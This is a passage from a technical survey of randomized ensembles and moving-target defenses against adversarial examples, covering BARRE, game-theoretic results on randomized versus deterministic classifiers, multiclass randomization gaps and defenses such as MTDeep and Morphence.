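For risks of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.54, the three quotients are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.18. The ensemble's risk therefore lies between 0.18 and 0.54.

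The upper bound holds because the gap identity implies that the ensemble's risk is at most the average of its members' risks, and an average cannot exceed its largest term.

For the lower bound, consider an attacker who targets only the most probable vulnerable member at each input. For any level t between 0 and 1, let k be the number of members with a drawing probability of at least t. If k is not zero, at least one of these members has a risk of R_k or more, because only k − 1 members come before R_k in the sorted list. The share of inputs on which the attacker succeeds with probability at least t is therefore at least R_k, which is at least k × m, where m is the smallest quotient R_k / k. Integrating this share over t from 0 to 1 gives the attacker's average success, and integrating k gives the sum of the drawing probabilities, which is 1. This attacker's average success is therefore at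 least m, and so is the best attacker's.

The bounds are tight, so no narrower range follows from the members' risks alone. Suppose all three members are vulnerable on 40% of inputs, the second and third on another 10%, and only the third on a further 4%. If no single change to an input fools two members, drawing each member with equal probability gives the attacker a 1/3 chance of success on 54% of inputs, for a risk of 0.18. If instead a single change can fool every member that is vulnerable on a given input, the risk is 0.48, the average of the members' risks. The defender would then do better to use only the first member, whose risk is 0.40.

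The upper bound guarantees that drawing a member at random is no worse than always using the weakest member, whatever probabilities the defender chooses and however much the members' weaknesses overlap. An ensemble that adds its members' scores has no such guarantee and can be less robust than every one of them. The upper bound doesn't guarantee that randomization helps, however. In the example, the bound is 0.54, well above the risk of 0.40 that the defender could have had with a single model. The bound ensures that random drawing is almost as robust as using the best member only when the members are about equally robust.

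The lower bound limits what any training method can achieve with members of given risks. It can be reached only if the members are never jointly vulnerable, and such members may not exist. Even so, the bound implies that with two members, the first alone is always better if the second's risk is more than twice as high. For larger ensembles, Dbouk and Shanbhag suggest as a rule of thumb that the risk of member m + 1 should be at most (1 + 1/m) times that of member m. For example, if the first three members have risks of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.54, the fourth member's risk should be at most 0.72.

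The lower bound also rules out BAT's published accuracy of 55%. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, its second network has no robustness, so its risk is 1. The first network's risk was presumably about 0.58, since adversarial training alone kept 42% accuracy. The lower bound on the pair's risk is the smaller of 0.58 and 1/2, so the pair's accuracy could not have exceeded 50%, whatever the probability of drawing each network.

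### BARRE

Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design BARRE, a boosting algorithm for training robust randomized ensembles. Boosting trains members one after another, each to make up for the weaknesses of those before it. BARRE's first member is an ordinary adversarially trained network, and each later member starts as a copy of the previous one. For every batch of training images, BARRE attacks the current ensemble, including the new member, and trains the new member on the altered images. Every ten passes through the data, it recalculates the probabilities of drawing each member, using the list of candidates for ensembles of up to three members and OSP for larger ones.

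BARRE includes the new member in the attack so that this member is not left defenseless, as BAT's second network is. In the two-member formula, the method is meant to keep R₂ low while increasing a, the share of inputs where each member can be fooled but no single perturbation fools both.

BARRE trains against the averaged-gradient attack, even though ARC finds more harmful changes. When Dbouk and Shanbhag trained with ARC instead, the ensemble was more accurate on unaltered test images but much easier to fool. It did very well under attack on the training images, so they suspect that what it learned from ARC's changes didn't carry over to new images.

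They tested the finished ensembles with a modified ARC that goes through the members in random order. On CIFAR-10, with l-infinity changes up to 8/255, four ResNet-18 networks trained with BARRE had a robust accuracy of 52.13%, compared with 48.72% for a single adversarially trained network. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 80.96% to 83.54%. MRBoost, a boosting method for ensembles that add their members' scores, reached 52.15% with the same number of networks, but it must run all four for each prediction.

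Much of this improvement doesn't require BARRE. Four networks trained adversarially from different random starting points, with no attempt to make them differ, reached 51.43% robust accuracy when the defender drew one at random. Drawing from MRBoost's members gave 51.82%, 0.31 percentage points below BARRE. Smaller networks gained more. With five ResNet-20 members, BARRE raised robust accuracy from 41.99% to 47.35%, while independent training reached 45.77%.

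The gap identity shows where the gains come from. Dbouk and Shanbhag also attacked each ResNet-18 member on its own. All three ensembles drew their members with equal probability, so each ensemble's accuracy minus its members' average accuracy estimates its matching penny gap.

| Four ResNet-18 members | Members' average robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the random draw | Estimated gap, in points |
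|---|---|---|---|
| Independent adversarial training | 48.6% | 51.4% | 2.8 |
| MRBoost | 46.3% | 51.8% | 5.5 |
| BARRE | 46.0% | 52.1% | 6.1 |

BARRE more than doubles the gap of independently trained networks, but its later members are less robust. The fourth classifies only 43.09% of attacked images correctly. This lower robustness cancels most of the gain from the members' differences, leaving the ensemble with a net advantage of 0.7 points over independent training.

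Dropping a weak enough member can improve an ensemble's robust accuracy. In an MRBoost ensemble of five MobileNetV1 networks, the last had a robust accuracy of 33.40%, against 39% to 46% for the others. OSP gave it zero probability and the other four equal probability, which raised the ensemble's robust accuracy from 48.05% to 48.91%.

### The distance from the limit

The measured risks of BARRE's four ResNet-18 members are 0.513, 0.535, 0.541 and 0.569. The smallest quotient is 0.569/4, or 0.142, so the theory would allow a robust accuracy of up to 85.8%. But a classifier cannot be more accurate under attack than on unaltered images, where the ensemble's accuracy is about 83.5%, so the practical ceiling is no higher than that. This ceiling is nearly 35 points above the single network's robust accuracy, and BARRE gained 3.4 of those points.

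The rest is missing because attacks transfer from one network to another. Transfer brings J close to V at most inputs, so there is little to gain from drawing a classifier at random. In Perdomo and Singer's experiments, a single change within the budget could often fool every classifier in the set. *CEAR* (2026) explicitly trains ensemble members to reduce transfer between them, then verifies the ensemble with randomized smoothing rather than attacks.

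Adding members does little to stop adversarial examples from transferring between them. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) tested random draws from three, five and eight adversarially trained ResNet-20 networks, using the attack that builds up a pool of fooled members. With changes up to 0.01 in l-infinity size, accuracy under attack was 65.3%, 65.2% and 64.9%. If the members had not shared weaknesses, going from three to eight would have cut the risk by more than half. At 0.03, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 44.3%, but part of that may reflect a weaker attack, since all the attacks compared in their experiments with linear classifiers became less effective as members were added.

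### Measured risks and proved risks

The theorems hold for true risks, but the figures for BARRE come from attacks, which can only underestimate risk. This affects the two bounds differently. The lower bound still holds with measured values, because the true risks are at least as high, and raising the members' risks can only raise the smallest quotient. So BARRE's four networks cannot have a risk below 0.142 on the test images, and BAT could not have reached 55%.

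The upper bound is not guaranteed to hold when it is computed from measured risks, because an attack may underestimate a member's true risk. BARRE's weakest ResNet-18 member, for example, has a measured risk of 0.569, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 43.09% for the ensemble under any attack. That minimum would fall if a better attack showed the member's risk to be higher.

Later tests lowered BARRE's own figures. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre attacked the published ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks with changes of up to 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. Its accuracy was 50.6% under the averaged-gradient attack, 49.9% under ARC and 46.1% under their new attack. An attacker allowed the full 8/255 can use all the same changes, so the original figure of 47.35% was too high. BARRE was still more accurate under the new attack than every other ResNet-20 ensemble in the comparison.

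The estimated gaps are even less certain, since each is the difference between two measurements. An ensemble is harder to attack than a single network, so its risk is probably underestimated by more, which makes the gap look larger than it is. For BARRE's ResNet-18 ensemble, randomizing the order in which ARC visits the members lowered accuracy from 53.62% to 52.13%, a drop of 1.5 points that is almost half of BARRE's gain over a single network.

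To turn the upper bound into a guarantee, the defender needs proved upper limits on the members' risks, which certified accuracy provides. If a verifier certifies that member i is correct under every allowed change on a share cᵢ of the test images, its risk on the test set is at most 1 − cᵢ. The ensemble's risk is then at most the average of these limits, weighted by the drawing probabilities. Several networks that each have a certified accuracy of 35.84%, like the easily verified network described earlier, would give a randomized ensemble that is right at least 35.84% of the time on the test set under any attack, provided the draw stays secret.

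BARRE's members are adversarially trained, and verifiers can prove almost no robustness for such networks at 8/255, so the guaranteed accuracy is close to zero. Even with certified members, this argument guarantees only the average of their certified accuracies, which cannot exceed that of the best member. Proving an improvement over the best member requires a lower bound on the matching penny gap. To get one, a verifier must show, input by input, that no single allowed change fools certain members at the same time.

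## Can a randomized classifier beat every deterministic one?

A randomized ensemble can be more robust than each of its members but less robust than some other deterministic classifier. Theorems from 2020 and 2021 seemed to show that randomness gives the defender an advantage no deterministic classifier can match. A 2023 theorem rules out this advantage in tasks with two classes, but later work describes tasks with three or more classes where it exists. The results are compatible because they differ in the penalty for an attack, the classifiers compared, and the number of classes.

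### When attacking has a cost

The argument for randomness is based on a game in which the defender picks a classifier, the attacker picks a change for every input, and whatever one side gains the other loses. A pure equilibrium is a pair of non-random choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own. Pinot and colleagues, who proposed Boosted Adversarial Training, proved that no pure equilibrium exists if the attacker incurs a small penalty for attacking.

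The penalty is either a fixed amount λ, between 0 and 1, for every input the attacker moves, or λ times the distance moved. The proof also assumes that there are two classes, that the classifier's score varies continuously with the input, and that inputs of either class can occur anywhere.

The attacker is penalized for moving an input, so the best attack moves only inputs that it can turn into errors. These are the correctly classified inputs close to the decision boundary, and the attack moves them across it. This leaves no positive inputs in a strip on the positive side of the boundary, as wide as the attacker's budget. Any inputs still there are negative, so the defender should now predict negative in the strip. The original classifier predicts positive there, so it is not the best reply to the best attack on it. This holds for every classifier, so no pair of classifier and attack is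 stable.

Without the penalty, the proof fails. Pinot and colleagues give the example of two classes whose inputs form bell curves on a line. An attacker who faces no penalty pushes every input towards the other class by the maximum allowed distance. The best boundary stays where it was, so neither the attacker nor the defender gains by changing strategy.

Their second theorem constructs a better mixture for any given classifier h₁. The defender works out the best attack on h₁, takes the best reply to that attack as h₂, and draws h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise. If α is below 1 but larger than both λ and 1 − λ, the mixture has a lower penalized risk, which is the error rate minus the attacker's penalties. With a fixed penalty of λ = 0.3 and α = 0.8, three kinds of input show why:

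- If h₁ classifies an input correctly but close to its boundary, an attack on h₁ alone always succeeds and is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Against the mixture, the same move fools only h₁ and is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.
- If an input lies a little further from the boundary, the attacker can move it into the strip, where h₂ is wrong. That succeeds with probability 0.2 but costs 0.3, so the attacker doesn't bother.
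- If h₁ already misclassifies an input close to the boundary, h₂ gets it right, and the error probability falls from 1 to 0.8.

The mixture's advantage depends on the penalty. Without it, an attacker would take every 20% chance on the second kind of input, and the harm on these newly exposed inputs could outweigh the benefit on the protected ones. As λ shrinks towards zero, α must approach 1 to satisfy the condition, and at α = 1 the mixture is just h₁. At λ = 0, no α satisfies the condition. The theorem also shows only that each deterministic classifier is beaten by some mixture, by a margin that can be arbitrarily small, and not that a single mixture beats every deterministic classifier.

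### When both sides randomize

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, drop the penalty and let the attacker randomize too. In their first example, the inputs lie on a line. Half are negative and sit at 0, and the rest are positive and split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One member predicts positive to the left of −1/2, and the other to the right of 1/2.

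Each member alone has adversarial risk 1. Drawing them with equal probability lowers the risk to 3/4, because the attacker must move a negative input left or right, and each direction fools only one member. The positive inputs are still always misclassified, since the attacker can move them to 0, where both members predict negative. If the attacker always moved negative inputs to the right, the defender could switch to the member that is correct on that side. If the attacker instead flips a coin to choose the direction for each negative input, the defender gains nothing by changing the drawing probabilities. Neither side can then improve alone, so this is a mixed equilibrium.

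Their main theorem is that this game has no duality gap. The lowest risk a randomizing defender can guarantee, or at least approach, equals the highest risk an attacker can force by committing to a random attack before seeing the classifier. The theorem holds for any number of classes and any perturbation budget. It requires a bounded loss that doesn't drop suddenly at the decision boundary, and the usual 0-or-1 error meets this condition for networks with continuous scores if a tie counts as an error. The attacker always has an optimal strategy. The defender also has one when the set of classifiers is finite, but otherwise may only be able to get arbitrarily close to the optimum.

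The absence of a duality gap implies that no deterministic classifier in the chosen set can do better than the common value, but one of them might do equally well, so it doesn't show that randomness is necessary. Meunier and colleagues leave open when randomization is needed. In one of their experiments, the best mixture of ten random linear classifiers had a lower risk than the best single one for budgets above 2, but the comparison included only those ten classifiers.

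In the example on the line, a deterministic rule from outside the chosen pair beats the equilibrium. A classifier that predicts positive only beyond x = 3 always predicts negative, because the attacker cannot move any input past 2. It is right on every negative input and wrong on every positive one, so its risk is 1/2, compared with 3/4 at the equilibrium.

### The threshold theorem

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved in 2023 that a deterministic rule of this kind always exists when there are two classes and attacking is free. Let h(x) be the probability that a randomized classifier predicts positive at x. For any threshold α between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that predicts positive exactly when h(x) is greater than α. For every randomized ensemble,

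risk of the randomized ensemble = average, over α from 0 to 1, of the risk of the classifier with threshold α.

The values in an average cannot all be above it, so at least one threshold gives a deterministic classifier at least as robust as the randomized ensemble.

With two equally likely members, h(x) can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, so there are two threshold classifiers. The either-vote predicts positive if at least one member does, and the both-vote predicts positive only if both do. Each has half the weight in the average. We can prove the theorem in this case by taking a negative input and listing what the attacker might be able to do.

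| Best the attacker can do to a negative input | Error probability of the random draw | Error of the either-vote | Error of the both-vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make neither member predict positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make one member predict positive, but never both at once | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Make both predict positive with one change | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the random draw's error probability is the average of the two votes' errors. For a positive input, the votes swap columns, because the both-vote fails as soon as one member predicts negative and the either-vote fails only when both do. Averaging over the data gives

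R(random draw) = ½ R(either-vote) + ½ R(both-vote),

so the better of the two votes is at least as robust as the random draw.

The proof works because the two votes' errors are nested. On a negative input, any change that fools the both-vote also fools the either-vote, so the attacker never has to choose which one to fool. Picking one of the two votes at random gives the same answer probabilities as picking one of the two members at random. The matching penny gap between the votes is zero, as it is for classifiers with parallel boundaries, so the risk of picking between them at random is exactly the average of their two risks.

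With M equally likely members, there are M possible votes, where the k-th predicts positive when at least k members do, for k from 1 to M. If the probabilities are unequal, there are at most 2^M different weighted votes. The majority vote is not always the best of them. In the earlier three-member example, a single change could fool two members on 50% of inputs and only one member on another 20%. The majority vote then had a risk of 0.5, while the uniform random draw had a risk of 0.4.

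Suppose half the inputs in each of those groups are positive. A vote that predicts positive only when all three members do fails on every vulnerable positive input. It never fails on a negative input, because no change fools all three members. Its risk is 0.35, the same as for the vote that needs only one member to predict positive. The risks of the three votes average (0.35 + 0.5 + 0.35)/3 = 0.4, as the theorem requires. The random draw therefore has a lower risk than the majority vote but a higher risk than the other two, although each of those makes all its errors on one class.

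Pinot and colleagues argue for randomness with an illustration that omits the penalty, and the theorem applies there too. An attacker can flip 8 points against the original classifier, 7 after adversarial training, and 6.5 on average against an equal mixture of two classifiers. The either-vote and the both-vote over those two classifiers must also average 6.5 flipped points. The attacker flips a whole number of points against each vote, so one of them has at most 6 flipped.

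For noise injection with two classes, the deterministic alternative is a smoothed classifier with a suitable threshold. Ordinary smoothing uses a threshold of 1/2, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that 1/2 is suitable.

### Better rules outside the original family

The best vote may have a form that none of the members could have. In the earlier example with four data points in the plane, the best linear classifiers have risk 1/3, and an equal mixture of two of them has risk 1/4. The single positive point carries half the probability and has one negative point to its left, one to its right and one below. The both-vote predicts positive only in the wedge where the two members' positive sides overlap. No allowed change moves the positive point out of that wedge or a negative point into it, so the both-vote has risk 0. The either-vote fails on all three negative points and has risk 1/2. The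 average of these two risks is 1/4, which equals the mixture's risk.

Something similar happens in the extreme example with one data point and infinitely many linear classifiers, where each classifier has risk 1 and the uniform mixture has risk 0. A classifier gives the wrong class at a position only if its boundary passes through that position or separates it from the data point. For any position, this is true of fewer than half the classifiers, so a majority vote over all of them predicts the right class everywhere. The vote is therefore a constant classifier, which is perfect when the data consist of one point but was not in the original family.

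Gnecco Heredia and colleagues turn this into a general condition. If a family contains the either-vote and the both-vote of any two of its classifiers, then no randomized ensemble built from the family can improve on the family's best risk. Linear classifiers don't meet the condition. Neural networks can if they are allowed to grow. A network that contains both members can compute the both-vote by outputting the smaller of their two scores, or the either-vote by outputting the larger. This larger network has to run both members for every prediction, while a randomized ensemble runs only one, so the ensemble can still be the better choice when computation is limited.

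The family of all two-class classifiers trivially meets the condition, and researchers had already reached the same conclusion for it through optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues report that Pydi and Jog linked the lowest possible adversarial risk to a transport problem between the two classes, and that Pydi and Jog, as well as Awasthi and colleagues, proved that some deterministic classifier reaches this minimum.

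The example on the line shows this link. An attacker can move a positive and a negative input to the same point if they are at most twice the budget apart. Any classifier, randomized or not, then receives the same input for both, so its two error probabilities add up to at least 1. The attacker can match all the negative inputs at 0 with positive inputs from −1 and +1 in this way. Each class has probability 1/2, so no classifier can have a risk below 1/2, and the classifier that always predicts negative achieves this bound.

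The table sets out the assumptions behind each result.

| Result | Classes | Cost of attacking | Deterministic classifiers considered | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | Two | Small penalty | Any with a continuous score | Each has a mixture that beats it |
| Meunier and colleagues | Any number | None | Those in a chosen set | With randomness on both sides, the order of moves does not matter |
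| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues | Two | None | Votes over the members | One vote is at least as robust as the random draw |
| Pydi and Jog; Awasthi and colleagues | Two | None | All | A deterministic classifier reaches the lowest risk |

### Three or more classes

With three classes, errors are no longer nested, and the theorem fails. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim found a counterexample while extending the transport approach to several classes in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2022). Their counterexample has three equally likely inputs, one from each class. The attacker can move any two of them to a common position, but not all three.

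A deterministic classifier predicts one class at each of the three meeting places. To protect one input, it must predict that input's class at both places the input can reach, which exposes the other two inputs. It can therefore protect at most one of the three, so its risk is at least 2/3. A randomized classifier can choose between the two relevant classes with equal probability at each meeting place. It is then right half the time wherever the attacker moves an input, so its risk is 1/2, lower than that of any deterministic classifier.

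The advantage depends on how common each class is. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) shows that the advantage disappears if one of the three inputs has at least half the probability, because always answering with that input's class is then optimal. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the best deterministic classifier is right 40% of the time under attack, and the best randomized classifier is right 50% of the time.

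### Conflicts as a packing problem

Dai and colleagues describe such situations with a conflict hypergraph, a graph whose edges can join more than two points. The points are the inputs in a finite data set. A group of inputs forms a hyperedge if they all have different classes and the attacker can move them all to the same position.

A deterministic classifier gives only one answer at that position, so it can protect at most one input from each hyperedge. It can protect any set of inputs that stays within this limit by answering at each position with the class of the selected input that can reach it. The highest total probability of any such set is the best robust accuracy a deterministic classifier can achieve, and finding that set is known as the set packing problem.

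A randomized classifier can protect inputs partially. Each input has a level between 0 and 1, the lowest probability of a right answer that the attacker can force. The attacker can move all the inputs in a hyperedge to a common position, where the probabilities of their different classes add up to at most 1, so their levels also add up to at most 1. Maximizing the average level under these limits is the fractional set packing problem, and the maximum is the best robust accuracy of any randomized classifier. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, define the randomization gap as the difference between this accuracy and the best deterministic one.

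One of their examples has five equally likely inputs arranged in a ring. The attacker can bring each input together with either of its two neighbours, but with no others. A deterministic classifier cannot protect two neighbours, so it protects at most two of the five inputs and has a risk of at least 3/5. A randomized classifier can protect every input at level 1/2, for a risk of 1/2. It can't do better, because the levels of any two neighbours add up to at most 1. Summing this limit over the five neighbouring pairs counts every input twice, so the five levels total at most 2.5 and average at most 1/2. The randomization gap is 3/5 − 1/2 = 1/10.

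Two members are enough to reach the optimum. At every meeting place, one member predicts the class of the clockwise neighbour and the other predicts the class of the counterclockwise neighbour. Each member alone has risk 1, since it misclassifies every input when that input is moved in one of the two directions. But a move in either direction causes only one member to err, so choosing between them with equal probability gives risk 1/2.

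The ring also shows why two classes are not enough. Neighbours conflict only if their classes differ, and in a ring with an odd number of inputs, giving every pair of neighbours different classes takes at least three classes. Two classes can alternate around a ring of four, but a deterministic classifier can protect two of those four inputs, which already gives it a risk of 1/2.

### What a gap requires

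Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues proved that a positive randomization gap requires at least one of three structures among the conflicts:

- an uncovered clique, a group of inputs that the attacker can bring together in pairs but not all at once, like the three inputs in the counterexample;
- an odd hole, a ring of five, seven or any larger odd number of inputs in which only neighbours conflict;
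- an odd anti-hole, the reverse of such a ring, in which each input conflicts with all the others except its two neighbours.

If a set of inputs contains one of these structures, some assignment of probabilities produces a gap, but other assignments may not. A computer can check for the structures in polynomial time, but deciding whether the gap reaches a given size is much harder. The paper conjectures that no efficient test can identify exactly which distributions have a gap.

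How changes are measured also matters. Under an l-infinity budget, which is common in image experiments, the positions an input can reach form a box. If every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a point, because the same is true of intervals along each coordinate. This rules out uncovered cliques, including the three-input counterexample, but odd holes and anti-holes can still occur.

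The same paper constructs distributions with gaps close to 1/2. In the simplest, each of K equally likely classes has one input, at distance 1 from the origin along its own axis. With an l2 budget of 1/√2, the attacker can move any two inputs to their midpoint but cannot bring three to the same point. A deterministic classifier can protect only one input, so it is right with probability 1/K (10% with ten classes), while a randomized one can be right half the time.

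This gap is sensitive to the budget. Any m of these inputs can be perturbed to the same point once the budget reaches √((m − 1)/m). Below 0.707, no two inputs can meet, and a deterministic classifier is perfect. At 0.816, three can meet, and the best randomized accuracy drops to 1/3. From 0.949 onward, all ten can meet, and randomness no longer helps.

A second construction also works for l-infinity and doesn't need a separate class for every input. It starts with a set of inputs in which no three all conflict with one another, such as the ring of five, and repeatedly replaces the set with six linked copies of itself. Each round multiplies the number of inputs by 6 but the largest conflict-free selection by at most 4. The best deterministic accuracy therefore falls by at least a third each round, while the best randomized accuracy stays at 1/2 or above. Starting from the ring of five, one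 round gives 30 inputs, of which a deterministic classifier can protect at most 8, or 27%. After five rounds, it can protect at most 2,048 of 38,880, or about 5%. Under l-infinity the construction uses one dimension per input, so the five-round example has 38,880 dimensions, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

### Gaps in real data

Dai and colleagues looked for conflicts among real images, treating the training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 as the whole distribution and measuring perturbations in the l2 norm. Solving the exact problem for ten classes took too much computation, so they used two bounds. Ignoring the larger hyperedges gives a lower bound on the risk of every classifier, randomized or not. A guaranteed minimum size for the largest conflict-free selection gives an upper bound on the risk of the best deterministic classifier. The randomization gap can be no larger than the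 difference between these bounds.

The two bounds almost coincide at the small budgets used in practice, so Dai and colleagues expect little difference between deterministic and randomized classifiers at those budgets. For CIFAR-10, the lowest possible risk on the training images is still 0 at a budget of 2, four times the usual 0.5. At a budget of 3, they counted about 3 million three-image conflicts and 10 million four-image conflicts, but these had no effect on the lower bound. The upper bound rises sharply from a budget of about 3 for MNIST and 4.5 for CIFAR-10, so the two kinds of classifier could still differ at those sizes. The full distribution of images could also contain conflicts that a finite training set misses.

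Trained classifiers are far from these limits. The best certified CIFAR-10 model that Dai and colleagues checked had a risk of 0.6 at a budget of 1 and 0.8 at a budget of 2, although the lowest possible risk on the training images is 0 at both budgets. In a three-class version of CIFAR-10, adversarial training could not get the risk much below 0.6, even on the training images, at a budget where the lowest possible risk was close to 0. Larger networks helped only slightly.

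BARRE and similar methods achieve gains by drawing a network at random. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the threshold theorem does not guarantee that some vote over BARRE's members would do as well as the random draw. But if the l2 results carry over to the l-infinity budget used for BARRE, there is a much more robust deterministic classifier for the training images that current training methods fail to find. Random drawing would then help because the available networks are limited, not because classifying the images robustly requires randomness.

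## Moving-target defenses and repeated attempts

A randomized ensemble draws from a fixed set of models with fixed probabilities. Moving-target defenses either set the probabilities by solving a game or replace the models on a schedule. The evidence for these defenses consists of game values or test results, and neither limits what an attacker with a new method can do. Each new draw also gives an attacker who can try again another chance to succeed.

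### MTDeep's game

Sengupta and colleagues assume that with probability α the user is an attacker, who alters an image with one of the listed attacks. Otherwise the user is legitimate and sends an ordinary image. The defender's payoff is the accuracy of the network that answers. The attacker knows the probability of drawing each network and picks the best listed attack. A solver finds the probabilities that maximize accuracy averaged over both types of user.

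For the three networks trained on handwritten digits, the attacks had these success rates:

| Network that answers | Attack built on the convolutional network | Attack built on the perceptron | Attack built on the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.37% | 52.46% | 25.35% |
| Perceptron | 63.63% | 98.04% | 61.90% |
| Recurrent | 64.28% | 75.92% | 90.35% |

If every user is an attacker, the best probabilities are 0.274, 0.061 and 0.665, and each of the three attacks then succeeds about 71% of the time. Uniform probabilities would allow a success rate of about 75%, and the best single network would allow 88%. If no user is an attacker, the solution is to always use the convolutional network, because it is the most accurate on ordinary images.

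In a second game, the networks were adversarially trained and the attacker had a fourth, stronger attack. Sengupta and colleagues report an error rate of about 24% for MTDeep, worse than the 20% for the convolutional network alone. The 24% can't be the game's solution, because the defender could choose to use the convolutional network every time. Based on their payoffs, the error rate is about 23% when the defender picks networks uniformly at random and 16% with the best mix, which uses the convolutional network about 60% of the time and the perceptron otherwise. Even the 16% is uncertain, because they ran the strongest attack on only 20 images.

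### What a list of attacks can guarantee

Suppose a defender has two models, A and B. Attack a fools A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.3. Attack b fools A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. If the defender uses A with probability p, attack a succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.6p and attack b with probability 0.8 − 0.6p. The best p makes these equal, which gives p = 5/12 and a success rate of 0.55 for either attack.

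The best mix also depends on how often each classifier errs on ordinary inputs. Suppose A errs on 1% of them and B on 5%. Raising p, the probability of using A, then increases accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.04 per unit of p, but above p = 5/12 it reduces accuracy on attacked inputs by 0.6 per unit. If a fraction α of inputs are attacks, mixing is better than always using A only when 0.6α exceeds 0.04(1 − α), which means that more than one input in 16 is an attack. Below that share, the defender should always use A, even though attack a then succeeds nine times in ten.

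Now the attacker finds a third attack, c, that fools each model with probability 0.7. The value of the game rises to 0.7, and the defender cannot lower it by changing the probabilities of choosing each model. A tester who tried each attack on single models might have overlooked c, because a and b both have higher success rates against the models they target.

The original 0.55 is a guarantee for the attacker. An attacker who tosses a coin to choose between a and b succeeds with probability 0.55 against both A and B, and therefore against every mix of the two. Adding attacks to the list can raise the value but not lower it. Likewise, the 71% in the digits game is a lower bound on the best attack's success rate on those test images, whatever probabilities the defender chooses.

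The game's payoffs are averages over the test images, so its attacker has to use one method on all of them. A real attacker can do better by picking the best of the listed attacks for each image. Against that attacker, Dbouk and Shanbhag's theorem for two-member ensembles applies, and a setting such as 5/12 can never be the only best one.

Perdomo and Singer study the game from the attacker's side. They define the optimal attack on a set of classifiers as a random choice among allowed changes that minimizes the accuracy of the most accurate classifier. Their reweighting procedure gets within any chosen margin of the game's value, and the number of rounds it needs grows logarithmically with the number of classifiers. However, each round requires finding the best single change against the current weights, which is difficult.

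For linear classifiers, an attacker can find that change by searching every region in which all predictions stay constant. With two classes, five classifiers give at most 32 regions, but 30 classifiers give up to about a billion. Perdomo and Singer's faster method minimizes a loss that is positive while a classifier is right and zero once it is wrong, so the search gains nothing by pushing further against a classifier it has already fooled. With linear classifiers and two classes, this method provably gets as close as desired to a change that fools them all, if one exists, but there is no such proof for neural networks.

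They tested the attack on five standard ImageNet networks, using 100 images that all five classified correctly and changes with l2 norm up to 0.8. For each image they recorded the accuracy of whichever network did best. An attack on the networks' averaged output left this accuracy at 55%, and the full procedure cut it to 24.2%. No mix can be more accurate than its best member, so choosing randomly among these five networks would keep at most 24.2% accuracy against this attack, even if the probabilities were tuned to each image.

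### Models the attacker has not seen

MTDeep assumes that the attacker knows all its networks, but other designs try to keep the models secret. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, consider driver-assistance systems, where a manufacturer installs the same network in every car and an attacker can extract it from one of them. In their defense, each car makes its own models when its computer is idle, by randomly changing the weights in copies of the factory network and retraining them. This takes as little as a quarter of the time needed to train from scratch. The copies decide by majority vote, and strong disagreement among them raises an alarm so that a person can take over.

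The evidence for this design comes from tests, in which attacks built on the factory network still fooled a newly made model 7% to 17% of the time. If a thousand cars each ran one new model, a misleading sticker with that success rate would fool 70 to 170 of them on average. Voting among several copies in each car lowers this number only to the extent that the copies fail on different images, and all the copies descend from the same network.

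*Morphence-2.0* also makes its models from perturbed copies of a base network. It retrains each copy on differently transformed images and gives some of them adversarial training. A detector sends unusual inputs to the adversarially trained group and the rest to the other group, and the defense returns the prediction of the most confident model in that group. Predictions are therefore deterministic within one pool of models, and an attacker who fools a single model succeeds if that model is also the most confident in the group that receives the image.

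After a set number of queries, a new pool of models replaces the old one. If this limit is too low, the system runs out of pools. If it takes an hour to make a pool and a tenth of a second to answer a query, each pool has to serve 36,000 queries in the long run under constant traffic. A reserve of four finished pools would allow a limit of 9,000 queries for a while. The experiments used pools of ten models and a limit of 1,000 queries. The white-box attacks had access only to the base network, so they tested only how well attacks on that network transfer to the pool.

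StratDef (Rashid and Such, 2022), a defense for malware detectors, draws one model at random for each input. The candidates include decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks. Rashid and Such score each candidate by its accuracy and error rates under simulated attacks, then select the best overall or the best of each type. They set the probability of drawing each selected model by a game like MTDeep's, by rank, or uniformly. The game's payoffs combine an attack's success rate with the number of altered programs it produced, so the game's value is not a success probability even for the listed attacks.

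| Defense | What answers an input | When the models change | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTDeep | One network, drawn at random | Never | Game value for listed attacks |
| Song and colleagues | A vote of locally made models | When the device is idle | Tests |
| Morphence-2.0 | The most confident model | After a set number of queries | Tests |
| StratDef | One model, drawn at random | Selection depends on the expected threat | Tests, and in one version a game |

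In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn a near-perfect copy from the classifier's answers. If the defender switches at random between two classifiers, using one with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, the attacker's best copy disagrees with a share Δ × min(p, 1 − p) of the answers, where Δ is the share of inputs on which the two classifiers differ. Two classifiers that each err on at most 3% of inputs differ on at most 6%, so the attacker's best copy disagrees with at most 3% of the answers. The theorem concerns ordinary inputs. It does not establish how many answers an attacker needs to copy a particular deep network, or whether the copy will have the same adversarial examples.

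### Tests on malware detectors

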